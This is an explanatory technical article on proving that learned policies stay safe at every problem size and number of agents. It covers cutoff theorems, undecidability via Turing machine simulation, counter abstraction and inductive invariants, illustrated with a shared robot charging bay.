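# Certifying a learned policy's safety for every problem size and any number of agents

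## What it means to guarantee safety at every size

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand or obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the rule to collect more of it. Tests alone give limited assurance about a learned policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that unsafe behaviour may appear only under rare conditions or after many steps.

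Training takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a policy on small cases, such as a simulated warehouse with four robots, and then use it in a warehouse with forty or four hundred. Guaranteeing safety at every size means proving that the policy is safe in infinitely many systems, one for each number of robots. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of programs, have worked on such problems since the 1980s, mostly for communication protocols and computer hardware.

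### The problem

An instance family is an infinite set of systems M(1), M(2), M(3), ... that share one description and differ in a size n. Each M(n) includes the policy and the environment it acts on, so it has definite starting states and, from every state, a definite set of possible next steps. A safety property is a statement that some bad state, such as a collision, is never reached. The problem is to determine, given the policy and the family, whether the safety property holds in M(n) for every n.

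*Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues) calls the general version of this question, which also covers properties other than safety, the parameterized model checking problem. Model checking is an automatic search through the states that a system can reach. One sequence of steps that reaches an unsafe state at one size is enough to answer "no", but answering "yes" requires a certificate, which is a finite object, such as a proof, that can be checked to establish the property for every instance it covers.

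A guarantee at every size concerns one policy, fixed before the size n is chosen. This demands more than having a good policy for each n. Maderbacher and Bloem, who construct controllers automatically, note in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) that a task can have a correct controller for every value of a parameter while no single program works for all of them. Their example is a rule that multiplies a variable by the parameter. At any fixed value this is multiplication by a constant, which their restricted arithmetic permits, but that arithmetic cannot express the general rule.

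### Three kinds of size

In a planning problem, n usually counts objects, such as the blocks a crane has to stack or the parcels a truck has to deliver. There is still only one agent, however large n is.

In a population, n is the number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes all n agents as copies of one template agent, which specifies their local states, their actions, and a protocol for which actions are available when. Each choice of n gives one concrete system. Each added agent both acts and is acted on, so a larger population can do things that a smaller one cannot.

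The third kind is the length of the input. The policy reads a sequence, such as a list of sensor readings or a written instruction, and n is the number of entries. This length often grows with one of the other kinds, since a robot that observes every other robot receives a longer input when the fleet grows.

Safety at every size is different from safety over unlimited running time. Marzari and colleagues define a fixed system as safe if, from every starting state, it is never in an unsafe state at any time t ≥ 0. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) uses the phrase "unbounded safety" for the question of whether an agent always remains in a safe region. A proof of either property for five robots holds for all time but doesn't cover six robots, while a proof for every number of robots might cover only the first ten steps. The two problems become similar when a policy rereads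 its whole history before each action, because its input grows over time. Marzari and colleagues list such variable-length histories among the field's open problems.

### Robots that share a charging bay

A small system will serve as the running example. A fleet of n robots shares one charging bay, and a lock on the bay is either free or taken. Each robot is idle, waiting or charging. At the start all robots are idle and the lock is free. At each step one robot makes one of three moves:

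- an idle robot starts waiting;
- a waiting robot that finds the lock free takes it and starts charging, in a single indivisible step;
- a charging robot releases the lock and becomes idle.

The safety property is that no two robots ever charge at the same time. The template agent has three states, and its policy observes only the robot's own state and the lock.

For any particular n, a computer can check safety by search, but the work grows quickly. With three possibilities per robot and two for the lock, there are 2·3ⁿ conceivable configurations, which is 18 for two robots and 118,098 for ten. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that model checkers in 2013 could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond, and this count passes 10¹⁵ at 31 robots. Better software can handle more robots, but no improvement will let it check every n.

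Most readers will see without any search that the bay is safe at every size. It is less obvious what justifies that conclusion, or whether the justification would still hold if a trained network decided whether to drive in.

### How one network reads inputs of different sizes

A neural policy is a policy computed by a trained neural network. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as max(0, z), to each sum z. In the simplest design, every input position has its own weights, so a network built for ten numbers cannot accept eleven, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is safe at larger sizes.

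Designers get round this by using the same weights for every object. A small network f turns the description of each object into a vector, a fixed operation merges the n vectors into one, and a second network g turns the result into an action:

policy(x₁, ..., xₙ) = g( merge( f(x₁), ..., f(xₙ) ) )

The merging operation is usually a position-by-position sum, average or maximum. Each of these combines any number of vectors into one vector of the same length, so f and g never have to change. When relations between objects matter, such as which block rests on which, designers often use a message-passing network, in which each node of a graph repeatedly combines its neighbours' vectors in the same way.

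The choice of operation affects what happens as n grows. Suppose that f returns 1 for a charging robot and 0 for any other, and that one robot out of n is charging. The sum is 1, the maximum is 1 and the average is 1/n. If g has learned to keep a robot out of the bay whenever the average exceeds 0.1, the rule works for fleets of up to nine robots but lets a second robot in when there are ten or more. A sum avoids this problem but accumulates small errors. If f returns 0.01 instead of 0 for idle robots, a hundred idle robots give the same sum as one charging robot. A maximum avoids both problems here, but it is 1 whether one robot is charging or two.

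Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer networks behind today's language models, is a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. The network gives each entry i a score sᵢ, and the entry's weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all entries j, so the weights add up to one. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, each entry's weight shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, much as it does in a plain average.

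These designs guarantee that the network produces some action at every n, but not that the action is safe. The usual verification tools for neural networks don't guarantee this either. In Marzari and colleagues' formulation, a verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output. Their version for teams specifies the number of agents and includes one such problem for each agent.

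### Why small sizes do not settle the question

Even if the charging bay passes every test with 1, 2, ..., N robots, and a model checker has searched all reachable states at each of these sizes, it may still be unsafe with N+1. For example, suppose the robots' program is changed so that a waiting robot enters the bay if the lock is free or if it sees at least N−1 other robots waiting. With N robots, the second condition holds only when all of them are waiting, so the bay is empty. With N+1, it can hold while one robot is in the bay, so a second robot can enter.

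In a fleet of N or fewer robots, the extra clause never makes a difference. It applies only when a robot and N−1 others are all waiting. That is the whole fleet, so no robot is charging and the lock is already free. With N+1 robots, one can be charging while N wait. Any of the N then sees N−1 others waiting and drives in. The construction works for every N, so success at any finite number of sizes does not by itself show that a policy is safe at every size.

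Nobody would deliberately write a policy that is unsafe only in fleets of more than N robots, but training could well produce one. The harmful situation cannot occur in fleets of up to N robots, so training on those fleets never penalizes a network for handling it badly.

Maderbacher and Bloem show a sensible method going wrong in this way. Their robot moves along a track from position min to position max while wind pushes it, and part of its task is to reach min. The method first solves two small instances, a track from 0 to 2 and a track from 1 to 3, and then looks for one program that fits both solutions. A correct program would step left as long as the robot's position, with the wind added, is at least min + 1. On both of these tracks min + 1 equals max − 1, and the method finds a program that uses max − 1 instead. On a track from 1 to 5, that program stops driving the robot left below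 position 4. The robot fails to reach its goal rather than breaching safety, but the cause is the same, because two rules that agreed on all the cases examined differ on a larger one. The method recovers because it also tries to prove the program correct for all parameter values, and the failed proof supplies a third instance on which the two rules differ.

Bloem and colleagues describe the intuitive approach as checking small values of n and assuming that any bug in a large system already shows up in a small one. This assumption has been proved for some classes of systems. Without such a proof, the approach assumes what it is supposed to establish.

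### Why no algorithm answers it in general

No algorithm can take the description of an instance family and correctly report, in every case, whether the family is safe at every size. The question is undecidable, as Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*.

The argument uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given Turing machine eventually halts. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that has finitely many states and moves a head along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every such machine.

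Let T be any Turing machine that starts on an empty tape, and let M(n) be a row of n small processes, each representing one cell of the tape. In Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014), each process stores the symbol on its cell, whether the head is there, and, if so, the current state of the control unit. When the head moves, the process holding it passes the control state to its left or right neighbour. The head begins on the first cell, so step i takes place at cell i or earlier, and n processes have room for at least the first n steps of T. If the head runs off the end of the row, the simulation stops. A state is bad if some process records that T has halted.

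If T halts after k steps, M(k) reaches the bad state. If T never halts, no M(n) reaches it. The safety property therefore fails at some size exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether the system is safe at every size would solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes from having to cover every n, since each M(n) is a finite system that a computer can search completely.

Checking M(1), M(2), M(3) and so on will eventually find a failure if there is one. But if the family is safe, the search never ends, and the checks completed so far never prove that the remaining sizes are safe.

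Safety at every size is undecidable even for simple models. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, cite a proof of this for finite-state processes that pass a token carrying a single bit one way around a ring. Maderbacher and Bloem show undecidability even for a single program, where the parameter is the maximum number of instructions it may execute.

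Every method for proving safety at all sizes must therefore give something up, and one option is to restrict the systems it covers. For example, algorithms exist for a broad class of properties if the token in the ring carries no bit. Esparza considers processes that have no identities and communicate through a shared variable protected by a lock. This is close to the charging bay, where robots have no numbers and interact only through the lock. An algorithm can decide whether any process in such a system, with any number of processes, can reach an unsafe state, though in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the template.

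A method can also restrict which properties it checks. Bloem and colleagues report that when processes in a fully connected group broadcast messages to all the others, safety is decidable, but whether something happens infinitely often is not. Even the safety check can be impractical because, according to Esparza, the time it requires in the broadcast case grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of every fixed height.

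A certification method can also accept "don't know" as an outcome. Maderbacher and Bloem's procedure does this, since it may run forever, but any answer it gives is correct.

Three older lines of work produce certificates within these limits. A cutoff is a size c such that a property holding in every system up to size c also holds in all larger ones, so a finite list of searches can settle the question for every size. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start, preserved by every step and false in every bad state. If neither the condition nor its proof depends on n, one proof covers all sizes. A general policy, also called a generalized plan, is a single policy meant to solve every instance of a planning domain. Research on general policies contributes ways to describe states and prove that a plan works without fixing the number of objects.

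## Checking a few small systems to cover all larger ones

A cutoff requires a proof that larger systems cannot fail in new ways. For the charging bay, the cutoff is 2, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

### A cutoff of two for the charging bay

Suppose some fleet of n > 2 robots can reach a state in which two robots charge at once. Take a run (a sequence of steps from the start) that ends the first time this happens. At every earlier moment, at most one robot is charging. The robots all follow the same rules, so it doesn't matter which two are involved, and we can call them robots 1 and 2.

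Now we delete the other n − 2 robots from the record of the run. Whenever a deleted robot is charging, the record would show a taken lock that neither remaining robot holds, which cannot happen in a fleet of two. We therefore mark the lock as free at those times and leave it unchanged otherwise.

Each step in the record must be one that a fleet of two could make:

- When robot 1 or 2 goes from idle to waiting, the lock plays no part, so the step is legal.
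- When robot 1 or 2 starts charging, the lock was free in the full run, so it is free in the record too. No deleted robot is charging afterwards, because the run ends as soon as two robots charge and those two are robots 1 and 2. The record therefore shows the lock as taken, as it should.
- When robot 1 or 2 stops charging, the lock becomes free in the full run and in the record.
- When a deleted robot moves, nothing in the record changes. If it takes or releases the lock, the record shows a free lock both before and after.

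Removing the steps in which nothing changes leaves a legal run of a two-robot fleet that ends with both robots charging. So if any larger fleet is unsafe, the fleet of two is also unsafe. A search shows that the system can reach eight of the 18 conceivable configurations of two robots and a lock. These are four with a free lock and neither robot charging, and four with a taken lock and exactly one robot charging. The fleet of two is therefore safe, and so is every larger fleet.

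Any run of two robots is also possible in a larger fleet. If the additional robots stay idle forever, they never touch the lock, so robots 1 and 2 can do everything they could do alone. This half of the argument is not needed to prove safety, but it rules out false alarms, since a violation found with two robots would also occur in every larger fleet.

Deleting agents from a run in this way is called projection. It fails for the modified program of the previous section, which also lets a waiting robot enter if it sees at least N − 1 others waiting. Deleting those others makes the robot's step illegal, so the shortened record is not a run of the smaller system.

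### Guards that refer to other agents

Emerson and Kahlon's *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (2000) proved cutoffs for whole classes of templates. Each transition in these templates has a guard, a condition on the local states of the other processes (as agents are usually called in this literature). A conjunctive guard requires every other process to be in one of a listed set of states, while a disjunctive guard requires at least one other process to be.

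Their worked example has the same three states as the charging bay, but replaces the lock with the guard "no other process is in the critical state". The theorem reduces mutual exclusion to a check of two processes, which succeeds. It reduces another property, that every waiting process eventually gets its turn, to a check of four processes. That check fails because the scheduler can pass over one process forever.

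Conjunctive guards make projection easy because a statement about all other processes stays true when some are removed. The theorem requires every guard to allow the initial state, so adding a process that stays in that state is harmless too. Emerson and Kahlon call the step from large systems to small ones the bounding lemma and the step from small to large the monotonicity lemma.

With disjunctive guards, projection may remove the process that satisfies a guard. For example, suppose all robots start on step 0 of a staircase with steps numbered 0 to m, and a robot may climb to the next step only while another robot is on its current step. A robot alone on a step therefore cannot leave. To get one robot to step m, the fleet has to leave one behind on each of the m steps below, which takes m + 1 robots. If step m is unsafe, a fleet of m robots is safe and a fleet of m + 1 is not. The cutoff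 therefore has to grow with the number of local states in the template.

The proof for disjunctive guards deals with this by keeping more processes. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015) describe the construction, known as flooding, in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*. For each local state that some process visits in the large run, the small system gets one process that copies the first visitor until it arrives and then stays there. Any guard satisfied by another process in state q in the large run is then also satisfied in the small run. If the template has b local states, the small system needs at most b stationary processes, the process named in the property, and one that keeps moving so that the run never ends, which gives a cutoff of b + 2. For properties that name k processes, Außerlechner and colleagues give a cutoff of b + k + 1 and prove that no smaller number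 works for the whole class.

A cutoff of this size may be of no practical use. With 100 local states, the system to search has 102 processes and 10²⁰⁴ conceivable configurations. For disjunctive guards and properties that must hold in every run, as safety properties must, Emerson and Kahlon found a way to avoid the search:

1. Start with a set that contains only the initial local state.
2. Add a local state if some transition leads to it from a state in the set and the transition's guard mentions a state in the set.
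3. Repeat until nothing changes.

On the staircase, the method adds steps 1, 2 and so on up to m, so it finds the unsafe step without working out how many robots are needed to reach it. It works because a large enough population can supply a process for every state named in a guard. Its running time grows only with the square of the template's size.

The cutoff also depends on the property. For conjunctive guards, k + 1 processes are enough for statements about k named processes, and the extra one again keeps the run going. Detecting deadlocks takes up to 2b − 2 processes, a bound that Außerlechner and colleagues prove only for a narrower class of guards. Deadlocks are harder to preserve because deleting a process may unblock another one, which removes the deadlock from the smaller system. If a template mixes conjunctive and disjunctive guards, no algorithm can decide the general question,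 a result Außerlechner and colleagues credit to later work by Emerson and Kahlon.

### Tokens that travel round a ring

Emerson and Namjoshi's *Reasoning about Rings* (1995) gives an earlier cutoff theorem for processes that pass a token in one direction around a ring. Aminof and colleagues restate its conditions, which are that the token carries no message and that the property refers to a fixed number of processes. The cutoff is 2 for properties of a single process, according to *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014). It is 4 for pairs and 2k for k processes, as long as the same property must hold for every choice of k processes.

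The cutoff is 2k because the k named processes divide the ring into k gaps. A gap matters only for whether the token passes straight across it or goes through other processes, and one process can stand in for any number of others. A ring with the k named processes and at most k stand-ins therefore covers every possible behavior of the named processes. When every process can pass the token to every other, one stand-in can replace all the rest, and the cutoff drops to k + 1.

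This argument requires that the processes have no control over the token's route. If they can choose both where to send it and which side to accept it from, the question becomes undecidable, even for two-way rings and properties of one process. Aminof and colleagues prove that when processes do not control the route, every family of networks has a cutoff for each fixed k and each fixed complexity of the formula, but they also give families for which no algorithm can compute the cutoff.

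*On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes that safety is undecidable for processes arranged in a tree or even a line, although neighbours communicate only by taking a step together. Fixing the number of communication phases makes safety decidable, but the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Agents that act alone or all together

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to multi-agent systems, where designers often want to verify what agents know as well as what they do. Their template agent has a finite set of local states, one of them initial, and a fixed rule for how each action changes the local state. An asynchronous action changes only one agent's state. All agents perform a synchronous action together, and only when every agent can perform it. A silent action, which changes nothing, is always available. The protocol, which determines an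 agent's available actions, depends only on that agent's local state, so agents affect one another only by blocking synchronous actions.

The properties have the form "for every choice of k different agents, a given condition holds in every run", and they may use the operators "always", "until" and "knows". An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable global state where the agent's local state is the same as it is now.

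The cutoff relies on two facts. First, the agents are identical and start in the same state, so a property of agents 1 to k also holds for any other k agents. Second, a run of n agents can be cut down to its first k. When a deleted agent acts alone, the remaining agents take the silent action, which does nothing. When all n agents act together, the first k can still act together without the others.

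Third, a run of k agents can be extended to n by having the extra agents copy agent 1. Each time agent 1 acts alone, every extra agent performs the same action, one after another, before anything else happens. When the next synchronous action is due, the extra agents are all in the same local state as agent 1 and can take part. Leaving them idle, as in the charging bay, could fail here, because an idle agent might be unable to join a synchronous action and would block it for everyone.

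A property that names k agents therefore holds in every system of k or more agents if and only if it holds in the system of exactly k. The program finds this cutoff, k, by counting the different agents in the formula, and no smaller cutoff is possible.

Copying also shows how narrow this class of systems is. If one agent can reach a local state, the whole population can be in that state at the same time. Mutual exclusion therefore cannot hold for any state that agents can reach, so the charging bay falls outside the class. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that they get the small cutoff by covering a narrower range of systems, and the limitation they name is that agents cannot respond differently to different actions of the environment.

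One test of the technique uses robots that each move along a separate track with positions 0 to 7. A robot starts at position 0, and the environment pushes it forward one position per round until it halts. It should stop at position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor reading may be off by one in either direction. Its policy is to halt as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. The reading at position 1 is at most 2, so the robot does not halt too early, and it halts by position 4 because the reading there is at least 3. A synchronous action between rounds keeps the robots in step.

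Two of the properties concern a single robot: it never halts before reaching the goal region, and it never leaves the region after entering it. Their cutoff is 1, so checking them with one robot proves them for any number of robots. Two others concern pairs of robots and have a cutoff of 2. The first is that when a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. The second is that it does not know that every other robot has halted, because their sensors may have given different readings.

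The check that a halted robot knows the others are in the goal region took less than 0.1 seconds with two robots, a system of 201 states. For comparison, Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked larger fleets directly:

| Robots | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 s |
| 90 | not finished | over 1 hour |

Only the two-robot check, together with the theorem, covers every fleet. The example is easy, however, because robots on separate tracks never get in each other's way.

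### Why properties and agents must not count

The cutoff theorems above all exclude the operator "next", which refers to the state exactly one step later. Suppose n robots act in strict rotation, one per step. The statement "each time robot 1 acts, its following turn comes exactly four steps later" is true for a fleet of four and false for a fleet of any other size. A formula can express this by applying "next" four times, so its truth can depend on the size of the fleet. Projection cannot preserve such a statement, because it removes the steps of the deleted robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite this ability to count agents as the reason verification with "next" is undecidable.

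The theorems cover most safety properties. For example, "no two robots ever charge at the same time" can be written using only the temporal operator "always". The theorems don't cover deadlines measured in steps of the whole system, such as a requirement that a robot stop within two steps of seeing an obstacle.

A similar problem arises when an agent's behavior can depend on its own ID number. Suppose the program contains the clause "robot 7 may ignore the lock". Fleets are then safe only if they have six robots or fewer. The first step of the Kouvaros and Lomuscio proof fails here, because safe behavior by robots 1 and 2 no longer implies safe behavior by robots 1 and 7. Replacing 7 with a larger number increases the size of the smallest unsafe fleet, so no single cutoff covers all programs of this kind.

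A rule that depends on how many other agents are in some state has the same effect, as with the clause about N − 1 waiting robots. Some systems need to count. In many fault-tolerant protocols, a process acts once it has received enough messages of a certain type, and this threshold may depend on the total number of processes. Maderbacher and Bloem describe research devoted to these protocols.

### Counting agents from the outside

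A verifier can count agents even when the agents cannot. Counting helps because, as Außerlechner and colleagues report, some decidable problems have no cutoff, even when every process can communicate with every other.

Counter abstraction drops the agents' identities and records only how many are in each local state. For the charging bay, three counters give the numbers of idle, waiting and charging robots, and a separate entry gives the state of the lock. A fleet of n robots starts at (n, 0, 0, free). When a robot starts waiting, the first counter falls by one and the second rises by one. This leaves 132 conceivable configurations instead of 118,098 for ten robots, and 1,056 instead of more than 10¹⁵ for 31 robots.

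If the agents are anonymous, replacing the original system with a counting system loses nothing relevant. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves this for its class of algorithms by showing that the two systems can match each other's steps. But each n still has its own finite system, so a proof for every size has to treat the counters as unbounded.

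German and Sistla's *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (1992) gave the first fully automatic method of this kind. Their systems have one control process and any number of identical user processes, and two processes with matching actions can take a step together. The charging bay fits this description if the lock is the control process, because a robot takes or releases the lock in a joint step with it.

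German and Sistla translate the whole family into one system of counters, in which each move adds or subtracts fixed amounts and no counter may fall below zero. Their algorithm then checks the behaviour of a single process in time doubly exponential in the size of the descriptions, or polynomial in the size of the template if there is no control process. They verify mutual exclusion by modifying the system so that the question concerns a single process. The problem becomes undecidable if formulas may refer to arbitrary combinations of processes.

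Emerson and Namjoshi, in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (1996), proved that verification is also decidable when a control process and all its users move at the same time, and that the memory needed grows only polynomially.

Counter systems such as the charging bay are monotone, so extra robots never prevent a move. Configuration B is at least as large as configuration A if the lock is in the same state in both and no counter is lower in B. Any move possible in A is then also possible in B, and it leads to a configuration at least as large as the one it leads to from A. A monotone system with a suitable ordering is called a well-structured transition system. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists such systems, along with cutoffs and finite abstractions, as the main ways of proving decidability.

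In a monotone counter system, an algorithm can settle safety for every size by searching backwards from the bad configurations. For the charging bay the search goes as follows:

1. The bad configurations are those with at least two robots charging.
2. The step before a bad configuration may be one in which the lock is free, at least one robot is charging and at least one is waiting. The waiting robot can then drive in.
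3. The step before that may be one in which the lock is free, at least one robot is charging and at least one is idle. The idle robot can then start waiting.
4. Going back further adds nothing. The only move that frees the lock is a release, and for a robot still to be charging after a release, two must have been charging before it. Those configurations are already on the list.

Every fleet starts with no robot charging, so no starting configuration is on the list, and the bay is safe for every n. The search never had to fix n because it works with minimum requirements such as "at least one waiting". Monotonicity guarantees that such requirements can describe every configuration from which something bad can happen. The search always ends because Dickson's lemma, a theorem about lists of natural numbers, implies that a growing collection of these requirements must eventually stop covering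 new configurations.

The check may still take very long to finish. According to *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026), verifying systems with any number of finite-state processes that communicate in pairs takes exponential memory in the worst case.

Monotonicity fails if an agent can check that a local state is empty. With the guard "no other process is in the critical state", one more process in that state blocks a move that was possible before. Emerson and Kahlon's cutoff theorem still covers systems whose guards are all of this kind. In general, though, a control process that can raise and lower two counters and test each for zero can simulate any Turing machine. Aminof and colleagues use such machines in their undecidability proof and describe this approach as typical of the field.

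### What the proofs assume

These guarantees depend on five assumptions, some of which individual theorems relax:

- Each agent has finitely many local states. The search at the cutoff size needs this in order to end, and flooding needs it because it keeps one process for every local state. Some infinite cases are still manageable. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards* (2014) proves a cutoff for agents that carry clocks.
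- The agents are identical. They are copies of one template, or of a fixed number of templates such as readers and writers, and their rules do not mention their numbers. A theorem can sometimes rely on a different regularity. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) obtains a cutoff for programs that convert one software model into another, using limits on the patterns that a rule can match instead of symmetry between processes.
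- Communication is restricted, for example to guards of one kind, a token without a message, or steps that agents take in pairs or all together. Each restriction needs its own theorem. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) observes that most cutoff methods need special tuning for each subclass of systems, and its authors knew of no cutoffs for the systems they studied.
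- The property is restricted. It names a fixed number of agents and does not use "next".
- Added agents leave existing behaviours possible. A newcomer must have something harmless to do, such as staying idle or copying another agent, and its presence must not change what the others can do.

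## Invariants that hold at every size

A cutoff proof turns a run of a large system into a run of a small one, and every step must remain valid after the change. A proof by inductive invariant only requires checking one step at a time, so it can work for systems with no known cutoff, but a person or program must first find the invariant.

### Three conditions

A condition I on states is an inductive invariant for a safety property if it meets three requirements:

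1. Initiation: every starting state satisfies I.
2. Preservation: if a state satisfies I, so does every state that can follow it in one step.
3. Exclusion: no bad state satisfies I.

By the first two conditions, I holds at the start and after every step, so every reachable state satisfies it. By the third, no reachable state is bad. The induction is over the number of steps rather than n, so one proof can cover every size.

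An invariant may also include states that the system never reaches. In any safe system, the exact set of reachable states meets all three requirements, but it may have no short description that works for every n. A looser condition is often easier to write down and check. Barrier functions serve a similar purpose for systems whose state changes continuously.

### The invariant of the charging bay

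In the charging bay, the safety property that no two robots charge at the same time cannot serve as the invariant on its own. It holds at the start and excludes the bad states, but some steps do not preserve it. If robot 1 is charging, robot 2 is waiting and the lock is free, the property holds because only one robot is charging. Robot 2 can then take the lock and start charging, which violates the property.

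Verification researchers call such a step a counterexample to induction. It does not reveal a fault in the bay, which never reaches the first of these two states, because a robot always takes the lock on its way in. The candidate is simply too weak to rule that state out. The remedy is to add the missing fact:

- A: for any two different robots i and j, at most one of them is charging.
- B: for every robot i, if i is charging, the lock is taken.

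At the start all robots are idle, so A and B both hold. Now suppose that they hold in some state and that robot r makes a move:

- If r goes from idle to waiting, no robot starts charging and the lock does not change, so A and B still hold.
- If r starts charging, the lock was free, so by B no robot was charging. Afterwards r is the only one charging and the lock is taken.
- If r stops charging, then by A it was the only robot charging. Afterwards no robot is charging, so A and B hold whatever the state of the lock.

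This completes the proof for fleets of every size, because it involves only r and one or two other robots, and "for every robot" covers the rest, however many there are.

B is not preserved on its own either. If two robots were charging, one could leave and free the lock while the other stayed. Each condition relies on the other, so a search that tested candidates one by one would reject both. The backward search in the previous section produces the same invariant, since in fleets of two or more, the configurations it never listed are exactly those that satisfy A and B.

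Attempting a proof also reveals the flaw in the modified program that lets a waiting robot ignore the lock if it sees at least N − 1 others waiting. A and B allow another robot to be charging at that moment, so the proof that every step preserves them fails. The failing step occurs in a fleet of N + 1 robots.

### Checking a candidate for all n

Preservation must hold for infinitely many fleets. *Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants* (Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck, 2001) showed that, for a broad class of systems, a computer can determine whether preservation holds by examining a few small fleets. In these systems, each process has a fixed, finite set of local states, and the program may compare process identities only for equality.

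Suppose a step in a fleet of 50 robots breaks condition A. The violation involves at most three robots, the one that moves and the two that are charging afterwards. If we delete the others, the state before the step still satisfies A and B, since removing robots cannot make a "for every robot" statement false. The step is still legal, and the same two robots are charging after it. Any such failure would therefore also occur with two or three robots, so checking those fleets is enough.

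Pnueli and colleagues give a general bound of 2b + 3 for invariants about pairs of processes and 2b + 2 for invariants about single processes, where b is the number of variables that store the identity of a process. Each such variable counts twice because it may identify one process before the step and another after it.

These bounds are cutoffs for a single step, which are easier to obtain than cutoffs for entire runs. Pnueli and colleagues verify, among other examples, a protocol by Steven German in which any number of clients request shared or exclusive access to a line of cache memory. Its transitions mix conjunctive and disjunctive guards, so Emerson and Kahlon's cutoff theorems do not apply. Using only the system with four clients, they prove that, for any number of clients, no other client has access while one has exclusive access. Their method is sound, so it never declares an unsafe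 system safe, but it is incomplete, so it may fail to find an invariant for a safe one.

Other tools get the same effect by restricting the logic in which users write the system and its invariant. Ivy, an interactive verification tool from 2016, uses a restricted logic called effectively propositional logic, or EPR. In its simplest form, an EPR formula has the form "there are objects a, b, ... such that some condition holds for all objects x, y, ...", where the condition uses no functions from objects to objects. If such a formula is true in a large system, it stays true after we delete everything except a, b, ..., by the argument just used for robots. For the charging bay, "preservation fails" is a formula of this kind. A solver can therefore either prove preservation for every size or produce a small concrete counterexample that helps the user strengthen the invariant.

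The restriction excludes some natural statements. Many protocols rely on quorums, groups of servers large enough to take a decision and chosen so that any two overlap. An invariant might require every quorum to contain an up-to-date server. Deleting servers may remove the only up-to-date one, and the small-counterexample argument then fails. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, object that decidable fragments exclude common ways of modelling protocols and may distort their natural structure. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) also calls the setting less practical and points to later tools that find invariants without it.

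### Generalizing from small systems

Pnueli and colleagues also obtain their candidate invariants from small systems. A model checker computes all reachable states of a small instance, and the method keeps only the information about one or two processes and the shared variables. The candidate invariant is that the same holds for every process or pair of processes. These invariants are called "invisible" because the program generates and checks them without showing them to the user.

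The charging bay shows why the choice of instance matters. In a fleet of two, one of the robots is charging whenever the lock is taken. This does not hold for every pair in a fleet of three, because the third robot may have taken the lock. A fleet of three gives a better candidate. Its reachable states contain 12 of the 18 conceivable combinations of states for robot 1, robot 2 and the lock. Both robots are charging in two of the six missing combinations, and exactly one is charging while the lock is free in the other four. Excluding these six combinations for every pair is equivalent to A and B together in any fleet of two or more.

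*On Symmetry and Quantification* (Goel and Sakallah, 2021) starts instead from IC3, an algorithm for finding invariants of finite systems. IC3 begins with the safety property and looks for a state that satisfies it but can reach a violation in one step. It then traces that state backwards through its predecessors. If the trace reaches a starting state, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, IC3 adds a clause that excludes the state where the trace stopped, and continues until the clauses form an inductive invariant.

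Goel and Sakallah's tool, IC3PO, runs this search on a small instance and uses the fact that the processes are interchangeable. Once it has learned that robots 1 and 2 are never both charging, it can add the same clause for every other pair without further work. It then replaces these clauses with one statement about any two different robots.

Some sets of clauses need "there is" as well as "for every". Goel and Sakallah give the example of a voting protocol with three nodes and three values. The nodes can be reordered in six ways and so can the values, which makes 36 rearrangements. Applying these to the clause "node 1 has voted for value 1, 2 or 3" produces only three different clauses, one for each node. IC3PO summarizes them as "for every node there is a value that it has voted for". Earlier methods that allowed only "for every" could not express such conditions.

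A statement derived from three nodes may still be wrong for four, so IC3PO searches for a size at which the resulting invariant proves safety for every size. Cao and colleagues note that this final step relies on additional checks of the unbounded protocol, and that no complete theory guarantees it will succeed. The method also assumes that the members of each type are indistinguishable, so it excludes ordered quantities such as round numbers. *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) attributes the success of this approach to the fact that invariants often change little as a protocol grows. It adds that existing tools of this kind have difficulty handling both cache protocols and distributed protocols well.

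### Language models as a source of candidates

An invariant can come from any source, however unreliable, as long as a sound procedure checks it. This makes the search a natural task for language models. Cao and colleagues built IC3Syn, a tool in which IC3 organizes the search and a language model proposes clauses. Each request to the model includes the protocol and a few concrete states to exclude. Model checkers then test the proposals, and the tool keeps only those that pass.

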